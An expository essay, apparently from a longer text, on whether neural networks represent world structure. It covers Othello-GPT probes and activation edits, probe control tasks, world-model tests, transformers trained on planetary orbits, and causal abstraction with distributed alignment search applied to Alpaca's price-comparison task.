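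*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the board as a function of the moves, and its "bridge principles" include the convention that maps each token to a square. As with the renumbered clock, the weights don't determine this convention. If we reflect the board in one of its diagonals and rename the squares to match, every legal game becomes another legal game, and the same network plays just as well. A given state of the network stands for A4 rather than D1 because of how people labelled the tokens.

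### Changing the board during a run

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations while it ran to find out whether it uses its record of the board. In the example above, black can play A4 because of the black disc on D4. If we change the record of D4 to white, the network should stop predicting A4, unless another line makes that move legal.

They made such changes with the nonlinear probe. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe read off the desired board $B'$:

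$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $L$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. Editing one layer isn't enough, because later layers also receive information from unedited activations and tend to restore the old disc. Li and colleagues therefore edited the latest move's activation after the fourth layer and again after each later layer.

An edit succeeds if the network predicts the legal moves of the edited board. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, the experimenters counted the illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions, plus the legal moves missing from them. They did this for 1,000 boards that can arise in play and 1,000 that can't. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream. They could also erase a disc this way. The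 table shows the average number of errors per board before and after the edit.

| Edit | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, possible boards (nonlinear probe) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, impossible boards (nonlinear probe) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour (adding a direction) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (adding a direction) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each misplaced move counts twice, once as an illegal prediction and once as a missing legal one, so 0.12 errors per board means about one misplaced move in 17 boards. The results on the impossible boards are the most convincing, because no sequence of legal moves leads to those boards and the network can't have stored the right answers during training. Neither probe was given any information about the network's predictions, so the edits could easily have failed.

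Li and colleagues also changed each square in turn to see which ones supported the network's top choice. In the synthetic copy, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense for a network trained on expert play.

But the network also seems to have ways of choosing moves that don't rely on the board. If it always worked out the board first, the whole board should be correct at an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the legal moves are often correct first, and more often as the game goes on. This was true even when they required only 90 per cent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway, so the network may be using simpler clues. Yet edits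 to the board still work after move 30, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them, so the board still seems to play a part in choosing moves.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

The accuracy of the probes would be much weaker evidence without the interventions. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, and it can also learn to compute the answer itself from activations that merely preserve the input. Both problems affected the many probing studies from 2016 to 2019, which, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), found many kinds of information in activations.

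Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is a probe that labels words in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog" might get label 7 and "runs" label 31, and each word keeps its label in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

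| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, far fewer hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. The control task shows that the large nonlinear probe can memorise almost anything about individual words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe is barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network (96.6 per cent against 96.3), but it is much more selective (31.4 against 20.6). Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relies more on recognising words, while the probe on ELMo relies more on something that ELMo learned.

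*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build them. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the task doesn't resemble language and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how briefly one can describe the labels with the help of the activations. The paper says that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

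The right control depends on what shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states recover it more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. The controls therefore include random labels for each position in the chain, and real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control.

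In Othello, the move number is a shortcut too. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each move, without looking at the game, is right 61.8 per cent of the time. A better shortcut is to assume that discs never change colour after they are placed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses this board without flips as a baseline for the released network. The linear probe for black and white does worse than the baseline, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This baseline is a harder test than the untrained network because it isolates the part of the board that can't be worked out without knowing the rules.

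### One board or many local rules

In 2024, researchers traced the network's computation neuron by neuron and found no compact procedure for updating the board. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rules that each cover a few squares and are usually right.

One neuron in the second layer becomes active when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, because a move to A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the neuron's activation doesn't depend on the colours of those discs, so the guess is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The same pattern one row down needs a different neuron.

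There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons in Othello-GPT that each detect a group of patterns for a single move, with almost no false alarms or misses. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns. When the researchers ablated these neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the associated move fell by 1.5 per cent on average, while the probabilities of moves to other squares hardly changed. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the associated move by 15 per cent, so the neurons there suppress moves. Some other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

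These findings count against the idea that the network has learned a single rule for flipping discs that applies anywhere on the board. They count less against the claim that the network represents the board state. The neuron for A4 changes the activations along the probe's directions for B4, C4 and D4, so the local rules still produce a record of each square, and the interventions show that the network uses this record to choose moves. The researchers also acknowledged that a more compact algorithm might exist alongside the rules.

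Another reply is that a transformer with eight layers could hardly work any other way. A person updates the board after each move, using the board from the move before. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer working this way would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60. Othello-GPT has to compute the board from the whole list of moves in eight steps, doing many calculations in parallel. Even an exact algorithm, rewritten to run in parallel, would look like a mass of local checks. The checks would count as an algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics if some short description generated all of them, and nobody has found such a description for Othello-GPT.

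The network tracks both the board and changes to it. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that records whether the last move flipped its disc. When they subtracted this direction for a disc that had just flipped, the network mostly predicted the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. It made 0.49 errors per board, compared with 1.69 without the edit. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for rules in individual neurons, but still describes the network as updating the board before it predicts moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) shifts the focus from the state of the board to how the network registers illegal moves.

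### Comparing the network with the rules of the game

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure (a homomorphism). For Othello, this would mean that reading the board from the network's activations and then applying a move by the rules gives the same board as letting the network process the move and then reading the board from its activations. The paper presents Othello as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a system instead of memorising patterns.

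By this standard, a low error rate per square can be misleading. An error rate of 1.7 per cent leaves about one wrong square on each board. The championship copy's rate of 9.4 per cent leaves about six, more than enough to allow illegal moves.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test for structure without looking inside the network. They treat the game as a finite state machine, which is a list of states with rules for which moves are legal in each state and which state each move leads to. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of a suitably reduced machine, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

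Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. They therefore use two tests on longer sequences. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different games that lead to the same board. The distinction test checks whether, given two different boards, the network correctly identifies the continuations that are legal on one but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. They also replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and counted how many games it still finished without an illegal move.

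| Othello network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The synthetic copy, which Nanda and colleagues and the heuristics researchers examined, passes almost perfectly, but the championship copy fails. Whatever local rules the synthetic copy uses, together they behave very much like the real game. Vafa and colleagues say that earlier tests made the two copies look alike. This is only partly fair, because the nonlinear probe's error rate was already more than five times as high on the championship copy as on the synthetic one.

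The tests may be unfair to a network trained on expert play. They count a move as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a network that has learned to predict good moves should give many legal but bad ones less than that. This may explain some of the low scores for compression and distinction, but it doesn't explain the scores in the last column, where the network only has to keep playing legally after an unusual move. A network that tracked the board could do that, however bad the move was.

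The same paper reports a case where a probe and the compression test disagree. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. In one trained on random walks, a linear probe recovered the current intersection 99 per cent of the time, but the network passed the compression test for only half the states. The street map they reconstructed from its routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The probe showed that the location could be read from the activations, but not that the network treated two routes to the same place as equivalent.

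These tests require a world with a finite number of states and known rules for moving between them. Othello and a street map qualify, but the planetary orbits on which Vafa and others tested networks in 2025 do not.

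## Newton's law and networks trained on planetary orbits

Physicists know the law that produces planetary orbits, so researchers can ask whether a network trained on orbits contains the quantities in that law. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the two bodies:

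$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also covers problems that the ellipses don't, such as the pull of one planet on another. But for a single planet orbiting a sun, both give the same path, so accurate predictions can't show which of them a network has learned, if either.

### Two angles in a bottleneck

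Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, designed a network called SciNet so that people could interpret its variables. Its encoder compresses observations of a system into a few numbers, and its decoder has to answer a question about the system from those numbers alone. In one test, the encoder received 50 positions of a pendulum that gradually loses energy, and the decoder had to predict the pendulum's position at another time. The encoder could pass on only three numbers, and a training penalty encouraged them to be statistically independent. After training, one number varied almost linearly with the damping and another with the spring constant. The third stayed nearly constant, because only two properties of the pendulum differed between examples.

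Iten and colleagues also simulated the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from Earth, week by week. SciNet received both directions for one week and had to predict them for later weeks. The bottleneck held two numbers, and the network could update them only by adding a fixed amount to each one every week. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) reports a prediction error below 0.4 per cent. The two numbers were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the sun, although the training data contained only angles seen from Earth.

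The rule about fixed amounts explains most of this. In the simulation, both planets move on circles at constant speed, so Earth advances about 6.9° a week around the sun and Mars about 3.7°. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes stops and moves backwards, so its direction doesn't change by a fixed amount each week. The rule also explains why SciNet stored combinations of the angles instead of the angles themselves. If $\phi_E$ and $\phi_M$ each grow by a fixed amount, so does $2\phi_E-\phi_M$, which therefore fits the rule equally well. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the test with bottlenecks of one to four numbers and found that two gave a much lower loss than one, while three or four helped only slightly.

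Iten and colleagues describe the result as a switch to a heliocentric (sun-centred) representation, like the one Copernicus made. The variables don't settle that. If the orbits have radii $R_E$ and $R_M$, the line from Earth to Mars is

$$R_M(\cos\phi_M,\ \sin\phi_M) - R_E(\cos\phi_E,\ \sin\phi_E)$$

A Copernican reads this as Mars's position minus Earth's. An astronomer who puts Earth at the centre can read it as a large circle carrying a smaller one, called an epicycle, and needs the same two angles. So the realisation of SciNet's variables is clear, but their reference to a sun-centred system comes from the people who read them.

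The design guarantees that the network uses its two variables, because the decoder receives nothing else. Showing the same for the Othello board took separate experiments. But the designers have to supply a suitable rule, and Iten and colleagues say that what makes a good representation is a choice, not a property of the physical system. Real planets speed up as they approach the sun, so their heliocentric angles don't grow by fixed amounts, and the same rule wouldn't lead the network exactly to those angles on real orbits.

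### Teaching a trained network new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer, with 109 million parameters and no bottleneck, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They turned the planets' positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The trained transformer predicted new orbits very well. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

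The researchers developed an "inductive bias probe" to find out whether the transformer had also learned Newtonian mechanics. They fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on a small new task and looked at how it extrapolated to other inputs, whereas the probes described so far read activations. A few examples never determine the answers for all other inputs, so the extrapolations depend on which inputs the network treats as alike.

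In Newtonian mechanics, the state $\phi(x)$ at the end of a trajectory $x$ consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Each new task labels trajectories with $y = g(\phi(x))$. If the network generalises from the state, two trajectories that end in nearly the same state should get nearly the same prediction, for any smooth $g$. Vafa and colleagues made 100 such tasks, each with a linear $g$ and 100 examples, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared the predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

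A network can score poorly on this probe even if it contains the variable being tested. Vafa and colleagues also tested a transformer trained on Othello, checking whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. It scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than a network without that training, which scored 0.71. It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Yet the same training raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent at identifying which colour has more discs, and interventions on Othello-GPT had already shown that such a network can hold a usable representation of the board. A low score shows that a network doesn't rely on the state when it learns from a few examples, but it doesn't show that the state is absent.

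### The force laws that came out

Vafa and colleagues then tested for the force itself. They fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force vectors for 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, while an oracle that looked up the two most similar states did well. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions, which they call galaxies:

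| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The value of the formula for galaxy 2 varies by less than a factor of two, although doubling the distance should by itself cut the force to a quarter. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

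All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, so the formulas are better seen as five unstable summaries of the same bad predictions. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample therefore goes beyond the evidence. The formulas do show that the function is far from Newton's law.

The comparison with the oracle isn't entirely fair either. The oracle received the planet's mass directly, but the trajectory contains almost no information about it, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the transformer two correct force values from every test system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned $m_1/e^r$. The test on our solar system avoids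 the problem because they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given ten force values from each of five orbits and asked to fill in the other 440. Most of the answers were poor, though the models weren't told in the prompt that the numbers were forces.

### Ellipses or forces

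*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the bins. Like the squares in Othello-GPT, the bins start with random vectors, and the network has to learn which ones are neighbours. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these vectors in the released transformer, and it recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. They argue that a network that represents positions this imprecisely can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the transformer still predicted positions almost perfectly, and the vectors might encode the coordinates more accurately in a nonlinear form.

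In experiments with a simple oscillation along a line, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors then build up from step to step until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, and the resulting networks predicted orbits better than the best networks that used bins.

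These networks still didn't represent the force precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past they could see. This table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes at the best layer:

| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size and components of the force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation suggests why. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newtonian mechanics gives the next position as

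$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + \mathbf{a}_i\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. Only the acceleration $\mathbf{a}_i$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, bends the path. A network given only two positions can predict the third most directly by computing something close to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse, which is less sensitive to noise, and the networks given 100 positions did make better predictions.

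Liu and colleagues present the limit of two positions as a minimal assumption, but they chose it because Newton's equation is second order and so needs exactly two. They also gave every system the same sun, so the force depends only on the planet's position and not on the masses in Newton's law. They rely on linear probes, which, as they point out, can find only what an experimenter already knows to look for. A stronger test would be to change the network's internal representation of the force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

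### Why the match needs continued checking

The difficulty of telling Kepler from Newton is an instance of the signal-to-symbol barrier, the problem of how a computer can tie a symbol to a physical thing that it encounters only through sensor signals. Achille and Soatto (2022) address this problem in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*. They define a concept's efflux as the infinite set of all observations it could ever produce, of which a learner sees only a finite part. In their account, the learner has understood the concept if it eventually settles permanently on a program that captures the whole efflux.

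In theory, such a learner can go through a list of candidate programs and always pick the first one that agrees with every observation so far. If the right program is on the list, and the observations eventually cover everything, some observation will contradict each wrong program before it. The learner therefore reaches the right program after finitely many steps, but nothing marks the moment when this happens, because a wrong program that hasn't been contradicted yet looks just as good from outside. Achille and Soatto give the example of pictures labelled "kitchen", a label that could equally stand for "indoors" or "white stuff". They conclude that a link between an encoding and a physical thing can form in finite time, but that an outside observer can't in general be certain of it in finite time and has to keep testing.

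For example, SciNet's two angles agree with every observation from circular orbits, but real observations of Mars would eventually contradict them. The experiments also show that some kinds of testing can never distinguish two theories. The simulated planets don't attract one another, so Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force produce the same trajectories. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the two have the same efflux and are indistinguishable, so observing more orbits wouldn't help. Telling them apart requires a different kind of observation, such as a measured force or the path of a planet that passes close to another. This supports another of Achille and Soatto's claims, that understanding physical concepts requires some control over what one observes.

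### Theory in the architecture

The architecture of a network also limits what it can learn. Achille and Soatto prove that a standard network without recursion can't classify every whole number as even or odd if it receives each number as a single input. Its output can cross the threshold between the two answers only finitely many times, so it gives the same answer for every number beyond some point.

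In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), Kieval argues that architecture also determines whether a network can serve as a scientific representation, meaning a model from which scientists can justifiably draw conclusions about the world. Scientists specify what the parts of an ordinary model stand for. In Newton's equation, for example, $r$ is the distance. Nobody assigns such meanings to the parts of a generic network, so its users can only use its predictions. Kieval thinks probes and interventions don't solve this problem, because they primarily explain the network rather than the planets.

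An architecture based on theory can partly fill this gap. Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers built in the constraint that estimated distances between amino acids should obey the triangle inequality, as real distances do. Such constraints give scientists some reason to expect that the learned variables match real structure, even if nobody can interpret them. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, uses a weaker standard and counts a network as a representation of a real system because its inputs and outputs stand for properties of that system. On this view, the representation is highly idealised, and we have no good reason to match the network's inner parts with parts of the system.

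The experiments on orbits give Kieval some support. In SciNet and in the network given two positions, the readable variables came from restrictions that the designers took from physics. Vafa and colleagues also cite a network from 2023 that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its designers had built in his laws of motion. But the network given 100 positions encoded the ellipses almost perfectly and made better predictions without any such restriction. It is hard to see why its representation of an orbit should count as worse. A restriction can also produce neat variables when the theory behind it is wrong, as uniform circular motion is wrong for Mars. And the probes that Kieval considers misdirected showed that one of Liu's networks encodes forces more precisely and the other ellipses.

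## A price-comparison algorithm matched to Alpaca

Liu and colleagues found forces and ellipses using probes, without interventions. When a network solves a problem in a few steps, researchers can design a very precise intervention test. They write down an algorithm with its intermediate variables, change the matching values inside the network, and check whether the algorithm predicts what the network does next. The theory behind such tests is called causal abstraction.

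Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that can follow instructions. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who studied shuffles.) Earlier tests of this kind had used small networks trained for a single task, but nobody had trained Alpaca for this task. The prompt gave Alpaca a price and two bounds, and told it to answer "yes" only if the price lay between them. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, for example, the right answer is "yes" for 3.50 and "no" for 9.50. Wu and colleagues drew the amounts at random from 0 to 9.99 dollars. They kept the gap between the bounds from 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, because Alpaca made too many mistakes with smaller or larger gaps. With gaps in this range, Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time.

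### Four algorithms that give the same answers

Let $x$ be the price, $l$ the lower bound and $u$ the upper bound. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Variable to look for | Answers "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | $L$: is $x$ above $l$? | $L$ is true and $x$ is below $u$ |
| Left and right boundary | $L$, and $R$: is $x$ below $u$? | $L$ and $R$ are both true |
| Mid-point distance | $m=(l+u)/2$ | $\lvert x-m\rvert \le (u-l)/2$ |
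| Bracket identity | the pair $(l,u)$ | $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ |

All four are always right, so Alpaca's ordinary answers can't show which of them it uses, if any. They do make different predictions about interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, one runs an algorithm $A$ on a base input $b$ but gives one variable $Z$ the value it would have for another input, the source $s$. The result is written

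$$A_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)$$

Suppose the base is a price of 1.00 with bounds of 2.00 and 6.00, and the source is a price of 9.00 with bounds of 3.00 and 8.00. The answer to both is "no". In the base, $L$ is false and $R$ is true, while in the source, $L$ is true and $R$ is false. If we copy $L$ from the source into the base, both variables are true and the answer becomes "yes".

The other two algorithms predict no change for this pair. Copying the mid-point gives $m=5.50$, which is 4.50 away from the price of 1.00, more than half the width of the base's bounds (2.00). Copying the bounds gives a range from 3.00 to 8.00, which also excludes 1.00. The predictions are reversed with a base price of 7.00 and a source price of 4.00. $L$ is true in both inputs, so copying it changes nothing, but copying the mid-point or the bounds changes the answer to "yes".

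### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition. They treat both the network $\mathcal{N}$ and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. One map, $\tau$, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. A second map, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if

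$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, we can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change and run the algorithm, and we should end up in the same state either way.

In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, which is to decide whether the first two of four items are related in the same way as the last two. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. An obvious algorithm uses a true-or-false variable for each pair to record whether its items match, then compares the two variables.

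In a small hand-built network, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If the first two items, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal, both neurons are zero. Otherwise, exactly one is positive. So the variable "the first pair matches" is true when the two neurons have the same value. One neuron isn't always enough to determine this. The first neuron, for example, is also zero when $x_1 < x_2$.

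Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own separate group of neurons, and a variable may be spread over every neuron in a layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow the network to be translated first, which means describing the same activations in different coordinates. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. They leave open which translations to permit.

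### Finding the coordinates to swap

Distributed alignment search permits only rotations of the activation space (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles) and finds a suitable one by training. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a variable of the algorithm, a layer and a token position.
2. The network runs on a base and a source, which gives the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$. In Alpaca, each has 4,096 entries.
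3. A matrix $R$ rotates both activations.
4. Some of the rotated coordinates of the source replace those of the base. The result is rotated back, and the base run continues from there.
5. Training adjusts $R$ so that the network's answer agrees more often with the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-M)\circ Rh_b + M\circ Rh_s\big)$$

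where $M$ is 1 for the coordinates to be swapped and 0 for the others, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, Alpaca processes the price of 1.00 up to the chosen layer, receives the coordinates for $L$ from its run on 9.00, and should go on to answer "yes".

The original method required the experimenter to fix the number of swapped coordinates in advance. Trying all 4,096 possibilities would have taken far too long, so Wu and colleagues gave $M$ soft edges, trained them along with $R$, and gradually sharpened them. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates.

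The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of $n$ test pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer after swap } j = A_{Z\leftarrow Z(s_j)}(b_j)\big]$$

These are the best scores over all the layers and positions tested, next to the approximate scores with a random rotation:

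| Algorithm | Trained rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A random rotation scores about 0.60 for the last two algorithms, because many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. Training improves the scores of the two boundary algorithms much more. One of these contains the other, so they are compatible, and Wu and colleagues attribute the larger one's slightly lower score to the difficulty of fitting two variables at once.

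The boundary variables appear most clearly around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later at the last token before the answer. Swaps at the tokens in between have much less effect. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the comparisons soon after processing the price and later copies the results to the position where it answers.

### Tests on new prompts

A rotation of this size has 16.8 million trainable entries, so it could fit coincidental patterns in its training pairs. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 and tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. It scored 0.95 on the new bounds and 0.94 on the original ones. Rotations trained on the ordinary prompts also scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With "True" or "False" answers, the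 match got worse in the top layers at the final token, where one would expect Alpaca to be preparing the particular word.

These checks were useful when the search was run on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which could hardly do the task. For some tokens, the search still found a rotation that scored up to 69 per cent, slightly more than the 66 per cent achieved by always predicting the most common answer. It could also find coordinates that shifted the network's output towards the words "dog" and "give". But the score fell to zero on all the new prompts and on a second network with different random weights.

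On 1,000 questions that Alpaca gets wrong, the boundary algorithm still scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues compare this with Alpaca's accuracy of zero on those questions, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right output. But a swap often changes the correct answer, so random answers of "yes" and "no" would agree with the algorithm about half the time. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore weaker than the comparison with zero suggests.

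The algorithm never makes mistakes, so it can't explain Alpaca's. A more complicated algorithm that made the same mistakes would match Alpaca better. But if that algorithm is the right description, Alpaca has computed exactly what it was supposed to, and none of its states is wrong. We can say that Alpaca misjudged whether 3.50 is above 3.40 only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. Geiger and colleagues, who discuss this problem in connection with misrepresentation, suggest that a simpler algorithm may predict more in the long run, or that the larger system may treat the wrong response as an error and correct it.

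The boundary algorithm also leaves out much of the detail. It has a variable for whether the price exceeds the lower bound, but it does not specify how Alpaca compares the digits of two prices.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and others objected that a successful swap can mislead the experimenter about where the network stores the variable. Swapping the coordinates may change the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. They called this an "interpretability illusion".

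A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose its input is a number $x$, its neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third neuron, because the second is always zero and the first has no effect on the output.

Now take the sum of the first two neurons as the coordinate to swap, and leave their difference alone. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the sum has to change from 1 to 5 while the difference stays at 1:

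$$(1,0,1)\ \to\ (3,2,1), \qquad \text{output} = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output matches the source's, and it would for any other pair of numbers, so this coordinate gets a perfect score. But the swap did not change the third neuron, which carries the number in ordinary runs.

This coordinate takes the right value when nobody intervenes, and changing it changes the output as predicted, so it even meets both requirements for a variable to count as used. Yet the information comes from the first neuron and the effect from the second, and nothing connects them until the experimenter adds them together. Forbidding states that never occur in ordinary runs, such as $(3,2,1)$, might rule out such cases. But it would also rule out the swap with Alpaca, since no real input combines a price of 1.00 and a lower bound of 2.00 with the verdict that the price is above the bound.

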